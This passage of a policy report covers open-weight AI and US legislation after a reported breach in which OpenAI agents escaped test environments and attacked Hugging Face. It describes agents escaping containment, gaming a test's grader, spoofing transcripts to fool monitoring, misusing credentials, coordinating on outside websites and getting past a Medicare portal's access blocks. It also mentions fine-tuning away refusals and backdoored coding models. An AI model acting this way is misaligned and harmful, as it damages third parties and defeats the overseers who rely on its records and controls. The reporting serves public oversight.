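Huang also made a commercial case for open weights, telling reporters they were "really important for the vibrancy of the whole industry". According to the letter, start-ups and universities can build on an open model without training one from scratch, and businesses can save expensive frontier models for problems that need them. The News reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued that running open models in customers' own data centres would help control costs.

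The letter also warns customers about becoming dependent on one provider. Anyone with a product built on Fable 5 in June lost access to the model without warning. A government directive cannot remove a model that a company has already downloaded, although it could make using the model illegal.

### The case against

The same permanence is the main objection to open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that increasingly capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights after release. The letter's signatories acknowledged that "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they thought a ban was the wrong response.

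Safeguards are the more immediate weakness. Some of a closed model's protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests, run on the developer's servers. Someone who runs a model from its weights has these protections only if they choose to install them. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further until it stops refusing. They can then use it without going through the developer.

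Nvidia replied that these risks "are not unique to open systems". The July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for this, because OpenAI had not released the weights of the models that carried it out. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, the letter's signatories warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

But the breach also supports Amodei. OpenAI's agents became dangerous partly because the test ran without the usual safeguards, and any user of an open-weight model can run it without them too. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could lock up the research model's weights, which would have been impossible if strangers had already copied them. So the incident shows that keeping weights closed does not make a model safe, but does allow someone to shut it down.

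The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker than it first seems. A programmer can read source code and find the line that contains a flaw. Researchers can test a model and learn something from its internal activity, but they cannot read its billions of numerical weights the way a programmer reads code. If they discover a dangerous ability in an open model, the developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

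For the same reason, Huang was too quick to dismiss backdoors. He was right that a model running on an American company's own computers need not send anything to China. But a developer could train a model to write insecure code in particular circumstances, and a customer might not discover this by testing it. That is a reason to be careful about where Chinese models are used, but not nearly enough reason to ban them all.

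On 17 July China's president, Xi Jinping, praised openness in AI at a conference in Shanghai and urged the world to oppose "overstretching" national security. Lichtenberg observed that Huang's campaign for American leadership now sounded rather like Xi's speech. The resemblance doesn't make the argument wrong, but it can't have helped the coalition with members of Congress who already thought Nvidia was too friendly to China.

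### What Nvidia gains

Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider adoption of AI through open weights could increase sales for chipmakers like Nvidia. If customers spend less on model access, they also have more left for hardware.

Nvidia also faces less competition from its own customers in the market for open models. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, which they can use in place of Nvidia's, but a hospital or regional cloud company that wants to run an open model has no chip of its own. The market is already large. At the start of 2026, Huang said that open models produced one in four *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model generates.

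Cheap open models could also hurt Huang's business. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models on enormous numbers of chips, and competition from open models could reduce their profits and therefore their spending on chips. Huang seems to be betting that sales to many smaller buyers would more than make up for this. Or he may not see it as a choice, since he keeps insisting that the world needs both open and closed models.

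Nvidia also publishes open models, which gives it a direct stake in the rules, but its models trailed Chinese ones. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on an intelligence index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had scored 53.9, and Moonshot also had a newer model, K3. A ban on Chinese models would have removed some of Nvidia's strongest competitors in open models, so Huang's defence of them suggests that he cared more about selling chips than about protecting Nvidia's own models.

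None of this shows that Huang was wrong. Anthropic's caution about open weights suits its own business just as well, because it sells access to closed models and was preparing for a stock market listing. Axios concluded that how a company makes money can help predict its position. The companies are therefore unreliable sources on how large the risks are, and a senator who heard only from Huang would have had good reason to ask someone without a financial stake.

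### Warner's response

After the meeting, Warner told reporters that Huang had made a compelling argument. Warner also doubted that restrictions would work, since Chinese models such as Kimi are available and more American companies are adopting open source. "I'm not sure this is a genie we can put back in ..." he said.

This was a limited win for Huang. Warner was mostly talking about what was feasible, and someone can think it is too late to stop open-weight models while still believing they are dangerous. Warner's published remarks do not make clear how far he accepted Huang's claim that open weights improve safety, and he did not promise to oppose restrictions.

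His doubt is well founded for models that have already been released. Moonshot had put K3's weights online the day before, and an American law could not have recalled the copies. But governments can still influence who uses a model by keeping it out of federal agencies, penalising companies that build products on it, or sanctioning its developer, as Bessent had threatened. They could also try to stop American developers from publishing the weights of future, more capable models. Each option would have drawbacks, and the last would leave Chinese developers free to keep publishing theirs, but the choice was less final than Warner's metaphor suggests.

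### Warren's complaint

Warren's complaint was more about chips and secrecy than open weights. She had invited Huang to a public Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, but he declined. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang to Testify* (2026), she had proposed that he explain Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China.

Warren's criticism of Huang in July was aimed at his private dinner with Republican senators, although some readers thought she meant his meeting with Warner. Her full statement, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), contrasts the dinner with his refusal to testify. It adds that he had also found time for a million-dollar-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and a trip to meet Xi. She wanted to know whether he had been "lobbying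 senators to kill bipartisan bills" meant to keep advanced chips from China's military.

Warren had made a similar complaint in December 2025, when Huang met Trump and then Republican senators behind closed doors (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). She accused him of lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over China for advanced chips.

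Warner heard Huang's argument about models that anyone can download, an issue on which dozens of companies backed Nvidia, while Warren was asking about the chips Nvidia sells, where its interests conflict more directly with the government's. Huang could discuss downloadable models with reporters in a hallway, but he was much less comfortable discussing chip sales.

AP's *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026) reports that House leaders questioned Huang under oath on 1 December about alleged chip smuggling to China. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) described him as largely evasive but said his answers showed a close relationship with the White House. He then met separately with the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which angered its Republican chairman, according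 to CBS News' *Nvidia's Huang meets with top Democrat on House Intelligence Committee*.

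## What laws did members of Congress propose after the breach?

In the days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, members of Congress proposed three main bills on the most capable AI models. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Another would send independent auditors into the biggest developers. The third, Mark Warner's, would make companies give the NSA access to new models before release. None had become law by early December 2026.

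All three bills were under way before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents had done. The shutdown bill carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The audit bill grew out of a draft published in June, and Warner had already planned to release his bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach gave the sponsors a vivid example, but it is less relevant to their bills than some sponsors suggested.

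### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in the House on 23 July. The bill would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if they earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. CISA, the cybersecurity agency inside Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

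A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. It would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of one. Any of these would count:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage.
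- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of them counts during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses.

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then decide whether a covered incident had occurred. If it had, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown of the model. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where feasible and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Officials would then check its compliance, on site if necessary.

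A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary didn't respond for five days, that would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

### Would it have applied to the breach?

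The exemption for testing makes this doubtful. OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, which is clearly a structured test, and the company could argue that everything they did was part of it. The government could reply that breaking into another company's live systems was not part of the test. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports the government because it requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". The government probably has the better argument, but the bill should settle the question, since its sponsors used this breach to promote it.

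If the exemption did not apply, loss of control would be the most likely trigger, and the agents would have met it by 8 July, when they regained internet access. Based on what the two companies have disclosed, the economic damage appears to be far below the threshold.

But the secretary must know which company to send the order to, and nobody knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, and OpenAI had begun stopping the tests. An order could still have helped, because inspectors checking the shutdown might have found the related model that OpenAI discovered still running on 29 July.

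*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as also addressing the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic's models in June. The bill probably would not have helped in that case, because the known complaint was that researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, which is not on the list of covered incidents. The secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, so officials worried about what a model might do would still have needed some other power.

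### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the audit bill, also introduced on 23 July. The other four sponsors were the Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and the Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and requires more of larger developers.

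A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. It would also have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following the plan. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result of the audit.

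The biggest developers would face a further check, because following a safety plan does little good if the plan is bad. Those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would have to retain an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the plan and the company's actual precautions were adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. Their work would cover models that a company used only internally, such as OpenAI's research model.

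Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This principle is reasonable but very hard to audit. Two competent auditors could disagree by a factor of a hundred about the chance of a catastrophe, and the bill leaves the choice of methods mostly to the auditors and the under secretary.

An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The auditor could not block a release, but the secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. A single incident would count as catastrophic if it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or did more than $1 billion in damage to property.

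The first order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would find it harder to repeat its Friday-evening letter to Anthropic, although it could try giving a different reason. The same clause would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give Homeland Security an overlapping power, so Congress would have to rewrite at least one of the bills if it wanted both.

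### When OpenAI would have had to report

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule fits the breach better than its emergency powers do. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Losing control of a model qualifies even if no one is harmed, and the bill makes no exception for tests. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a self-described non-lawyer, reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox.

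OpenAI's deadline under each bill depends on which discovery started the clock, assuming that the incident counted at all:

| What OpenAI's staff had found | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: agents using the package service as a way into other systems | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: agents had taken administrator control of that service | 20 July | 8 July |
| 19 July: agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems | 3 August | 22 July |
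| 20 July: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

A report by 8 July would have reached the Commerce Department three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. It might not have prevented anything, since the reports are confidential and Hugging Face would not automatically have received a warning. OpenAI also thought at the time that it had found a flaw in one piece of software, so its lawyers might have concluded there was nothing to report. The bill should define "loss of control", but it does not. Still, a legal deadline would have given someone at OpenAI a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on that service before the tests resumed on 7 July.

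The rule would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, before either deadline that the discoveries of 19 and 20 July would have triggered.

The bill's emergency power would have been harder to use, because the Commerce Secretary would have had to find a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. One could argue that the agents' access to Hugging Face's source code created such a risk, but it isn't obvious.

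### Warner's bill and his record

Warner had been asking AI companies to prioritise security since at least April 2023, when he chaired the Intelligence Committee. Reuters' *US senator urges AI company CEOs to take steps to address risks* (2023) describes his letters to the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI. He also argued that industry promises would not be enough and that the field needed "some level of regulation". In March 2026 he called the White House's outline for AI legislation a partial step forward that "lacks significant substance", according to the *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026).

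By July, Sen. Mark Warner had substantial AI proposals of his own. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) lists new bills on data centres, worker retraining, sexual images made with AI, and agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers. Earlier in the same Congress, he had worked with Republican Mike Rounds on a commission to plan for AI's economic effects and with Republican Josh Hawley on better data about how AI affects jobs.

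The Secure AI Development Act is the part closest to the breach. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. Refusing could cost $100,000 or more for each day the model stayed on the market. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design the tests that decide which models are covered. These tests would measure dangerous abilities rather than computing power.

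Warner's bill would require the access that is voluntary under the June executive order, but it would not let the NSA stop a release. The agency could only offer guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding also point out that the bill does not specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 21 days, or how a company could dispute the results.

On 23 July Warner used the breach to argue for the bill. He told Virginia reporters that people should be "concerned and scared" about AI tools attacking other companies, according to *Warner unveils AI legislative package* (Belmore, 2026). He compared mandatory testing with safety standards for drugs and cars, and said, "We cannot just leave this to the goodwill of some of these tech ..." He had already spoken with OpenAI employees by then, according to a Reuters report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished.

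His own bill would probably not have stopped the agents, though. Like the June executive order, it does not cover a company's tests of its own models. Its most relevant provision is a system for reporting safety incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, but reporting would be voluntary, and a company that had misread its own warnings would have had little to report.

After the July meetings, Warner seems to have turned to questioning the administration, in the 4 August letter he wrote with four other Democrats, rather than proposing new legislation on model safety. His remark that open-weight models were a genie nobody could put back in the bottle is also hard to reconcile with his bill. Under the bill, the NSA could examine an American open-weight model before release, but if the developer ignored its advice, nobody could withdraw the weights later.

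### Objections and replies

A switch works only if the company still controls every copy of the model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warned that capable models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and noted that researchers had already caught models trying all three. The bill would require the shutdown capability in advance and treat interference with it as grounds for action. This is sensible but limited, since in July OpenAI could still stop its agents but was slow to notice what they were doing.

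The bill is harder to apply to open-weight models because their developers cannot shut down other people's copies. Read strictly, it could stop large American companies from releasing such models. CISA would have to consider how developers distribute their weights when it updated the definitions, which gives it room to exempt open-weight models. Lieu and Moran did not say whether the bill would allow open-weight releases when they announced it. Nvidia and its allies had just begun campaigning for open weights and would have wanted a clearer answer.

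The triggers are also vague. Agents often misunderstand instructions, and "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe a fairly ordinary mistake. Lieu's office stressed that the government's response would have to match the severity of the incident. That limits the harm a broad trigger could do, but companies would still have to guess what to report.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of businesses that depend on a model the government shuts down. Anthropic's customers had faced this problem in June. The bill's sponsors had partly anticipated it. Their bill would require CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and would allow it to plan for customers to move to an earlier version.

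On competition, Moran said AI would keep advancing "and it should", but that humans had to keep the ability to control it. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argued that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", because companies with reliable controls would win customers in riskier markets. That may be true when a bank is choosing a supplier, but the worry about China remains, since an American order would not stop anyone abroad from running Kimi K3.

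The industry's main complaint was that the audit bill would be costly and intrusive. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the "aggressive" audit requirements in the June draft, ArcaMax reported, although his group supported the effort in general. Franklin replied that the bill targets only the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far because auditors can change their methods as the technology changes, while Congress would struggle to keep technical standards up to date.

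The bill would let the under secretary raise its thresholds for computing power and spending but not lower them. If developers keep learning to build dangerous models more cheaply, some of those models could fall outside the bill, and only Congress could extend it to cover them. Auditors would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. This immunity should attract more firms to auditing, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

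The states would lose the most authority. The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* called this perhaps the draft's most controversial provision. The July bill would block a narrower set of state laws, but with no end date. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, but they could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill would probably also block the Massachusetts proposal that OpenAI was backing.

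Peters argued that a single national standard was better than fifty different ones. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Subramanyam acknowledged that the bill was "not perfect" and only a first step, but he wanted something that could pass.

### Where the bills stood in December

The FRONTIER Act did not pass in 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One measure in the article has the same main duties as the FRONTIER Act, so the act may have cleared a committee. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a legislative tracker's page on the act, lists only its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. There is no sign that the AI Kill Switch Act or Warner's bill got beyond committee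 referral.

By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but did not expect to do it quickly, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus and a president who still opposed regulation. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their existing form before the session ended. Any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

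Democrats won both chambers in November, as Viviani (2026) reported in *Democrats win House and Senate*. In the next Congress, they will chair the committees and decide which bills get a hearing or a vote, which should help Lieu and Trahan. Democratic control may make it harder to keep the FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws, which are a large part of what the bill offers industry and many Republicans.

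Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass an AI law. They won a Senate majority of at least 51 to 49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so with 51 seats Democrats would need nine Republicans, and Trump could still veto the result. That favours the two House bills, which already have Republican sponsors, over Warner's. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

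Warner was up for re-election and had put AI at the centre of his campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). If he returns as the Intelligence Committee's senior Democrat, he would normally become its chairman again in January. He could then call hearings himself and would need only Democratic votes to authorise a subpoena. His AI bill might still have to start in another committee, but he would have a strong claim to a say in it because the Intelligence Committee oversees the NSA. In July he told the Virginia reporters that a Democratic majority should produce results, including AI regulation, rather than spend its time trying to impeach Trump.

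## Who investigated OpenAI afterwards, and what did they learn?

Members of Congress from both parties questioned OpenAI after July, but none is known to have forced it to answer. The most detailed outside account came from METR and Redwood Research, whose investigators worked at OpenAI on terms the company largely set. They learned a lot about how the agents had behaved but very little about how OpenAI's staff had responded. Later disclosures revealed many more cases of misbehaviour, including one in June in which an agent broke into an Australian government health portal.

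| Who asked | When | Request | Deadline | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reps. Ogles (R) and Ramirez (D) | 31 July | A briefing | None | None known |
| Rep. Casar and 28 other Democrats | 10 August | Logs and answers to 23 questions | 24 August | A letter on 31 August, without the logs |
| Sen. Blumenthal (D) | 9 September | Answers to seven questions | 24 September | None known |
| Sen. Hawley (R) | 10 September | Answers to 16 questions, and documents | 1 October | A statement to the press |

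### The House asks for a briefing

The letter of 31 July was bipartisan, although it appears on the website of the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, signed it with Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat.

They were worried that OpenAI's agents had got past the company's controls and that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". They also noted that a model's safeguards can stop defenders from using it to investigate an attack, as Nvidia had been saying that week.

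The letter did not legally oblige OpenAI to comply. Ogles belonged to the majority party, so a subpoena was conceivable, but he and Ramirez did not mention one. Neither the subcommittee nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly whether the briefing took place.

### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI and METR agreed on the scope of their investigation on 29 July, the day Altman was on Capitol Hill, and the investigators started work at OpenAI that evening. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data, which brought the total to six.

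METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The two agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of these terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing its intellectual property, OpenAI let them publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

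The investigators still had unusually good access. They got more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 *transcripts*, each recording what a single agent had written and done. OpenAI attested that these were unredacted, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or experiment on the deactivated research model.

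### What the investigators found

OpenAI had told the agents clearly to attack each program only through the flaw it specified. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's problems, and METR thinks that led many agents to the message board.

The agents then organised themselves more than OpenAI's July statements had suggested. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a word that OpenAI redacted, handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents sought out others that had little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' scores but help the rest learn something about how the test was marked. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for several hours joined in.

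The agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts. In a *spoofed* entry, an agent appears to run one command while running another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. METR found spoofed entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All of these were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

This is alarming for anyone who relies on such records to monitor AI agents. But in the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the software that graded the test and showed no sign of trying to deceive people. They mostly left their written reasoning unaltered, even though it revealed the whole plan.

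### The limits they stated

The terms excluded much of what a senator would want to know. The investigators did not examine the agents' activity in May, their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, whether the episode belonged to a wider pattern, OpenAI's safeguards, or its handling of the incident. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen that report beforehand and was not responsible for checking it.

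The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found no case of Sol lying to the investigators, but could not rule it out. It did find that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to check the summary, its response was that the first had perhaps been too harsh.

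METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it knew a damaging report might discourage them from inviting investigators in again. It acknowledged that this had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but stood by its conclusions. This is a reason to read the report's praise of OpenAI with some care. The factual findings are unflattering, so the pressure can't have softened them much.

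### Casar asks for the logs

On 10 August, while METR was still at work, 29 House Democrats led by Texas representative Casar sent Altman a much longer list of questions (Casar, 2026). Democrats also wrote to Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments too. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counted 51 signatories across the two letters. The Democrats wanted hearings, but as the minority they could not schedule them or compel a reply.

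OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and referred them mainly to material that was already public: its conference talk, its blog post, METR's report, and the technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, whose package software the agents had exploited.

In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called this insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs, and he said that six days of supervised access for investigators it had picked was no substitute. It also had not counted how often its models had reached the internet without permission, although it acknowledged in a footnote to its reply that they had done so in May and June. He also asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach. OpenAI's reply did not name any agency it had told.

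These were reasonable questions, and the count would have been especially useful to Congress. Casar was less fair when he wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI did continue testing after the June warning, but after the July warning it rebuilt the package service before it resumed. Casar set a new deadline of 15 September, and there is no public sign that OpenAI met it.

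### Blumenthal and the German wiki

By the time Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, left by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used the site for weeks to communicate, share ways around their restrictions and possibly impersonate its administrators. OpenAI's reports did not cover this activity.

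In his letter, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from METR and Redwood. He also asked about the board committee that is supposed to oversee safety, and about Astra, which OpenAI had released six days earlier while acknowledging that it was harder to monitor. Blumenthal signed the letter as an individual senator, not on behalf of a committee, and would have needed Republican votes for a subpoena.

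Blumenthal complained that OpenAI had limited METR's investigators to a single week of data. METR's report had already addressed some of this. The investigators formally had almost three weeks of data, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later, so Blumenthal was right in substance. But METR described OpenAI as very forthcoming and got more data when it asked.

Blumenthal overstated the evidence in one part of his letter. He wrote that agents had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort. The agents METR describes were mostly giving up their own test scores to collect information for the others, which is quite different from planning to mislead human investigators.

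Investigators soon found similar messages on more than ten other websites, including a high school chemistry wiki and the personal sites of Polish technology workers, TechSpot reported, citing Reuters. The activity was closer to spam than hacking, though the agents had bypassed restrictions to post the messages. OpenAI said the German posts were separate from the July breach, and that its wider review had found nothing comparable to the attack on Hugging Face in severity or scale.

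### Hawley opens an inquiry

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more power than the others who wrote to Altman. As chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that mainly covers disaster management, he could call a hearing himself, and his party had the votes to authorise a subpoena.

He made his inquiry public on 10 September. Axios, which first obtained the letter, reported that he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" because it had not taken more drastic action once staff knew that agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its August report. He demanded answers to his 16 questions, along with internal communications, technical records and OpenAI's policies on such incidents.

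A resignation at Anthropic that week added to the urgency. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hawley cited such warnings in his letter and asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

On the same day, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). Hugging Face did not respond to Reuters' questions about the inquiry. The company was no longer entirely outside the industry's lobbying, because Nvidia was by then buying it for nearly $13 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle.

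### The hearing that Altman missed

Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, the day before his deadline. He said he had invited Altman, who declined, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Jha (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to Skip Congressional Hearing* that Hawley criticised Altman for declining. There is no sign that Hawley sought a subpoena, which might have changed Altman's mind.

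The senators therefore heard about OpenAI from other people. METR's president, Chris Painter, told them that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of the agents' much more ambitious effort to cheat on the test without getting caught. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI deception-testing company Apollo Research, wanted independent evaluations throughout a model's development. This would address a gap, because the agents' earlier misbehaviour had taken place in training, long before any pre-release review.

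Hawley was more interested in who should pay. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought that negligence and consumer protection law might already apply to the breach, but he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred a clearer statute. Because criminal law usually depends on intent, he also suggested *strict liability* when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless.

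Others worried about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that many incidents may never become public. Hawley's deadline passed the next day, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published any answers or documents since.

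### Nineteen cases

OpenAI had meanwhile begun to disclose incidents more systematically. On 16 September it released six reports under a new disclosure framework, along with a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

The six cases involved unreleased models in training or testing. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists models that hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* also reports data fabrication, and quotes OpenAI's admission that the industry had not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

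OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. That brought the number of published cases to 19, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the four "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them.

The total counts only the incidents OpenAI has published, which may be far fewer than actually occurred. It is also a poor measure of danger, because it combines break-ins at other organisations with cases where models covered up their own mistakes in a test. Any rise may be partly due to OpenAI looking harder, and it would be a pity if disclosure made the company seem worse than competitors that publish nothing.

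### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines tried to get data from the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The service blocked it repeatedly, but the agent got round the blocks, entered areas closed to the public, read files there and wrote some of its own to an internal server. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the incident happened on 18 June and the agent is not known to have reached anybody's personal Medicare information.

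This case is in some ways more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, although it did much less damage. The agent was doing an ordinary research task, of the kind customers give agents every day, rather than taking a hacking test, and it treated a government's access controls as an obstacle to that task.

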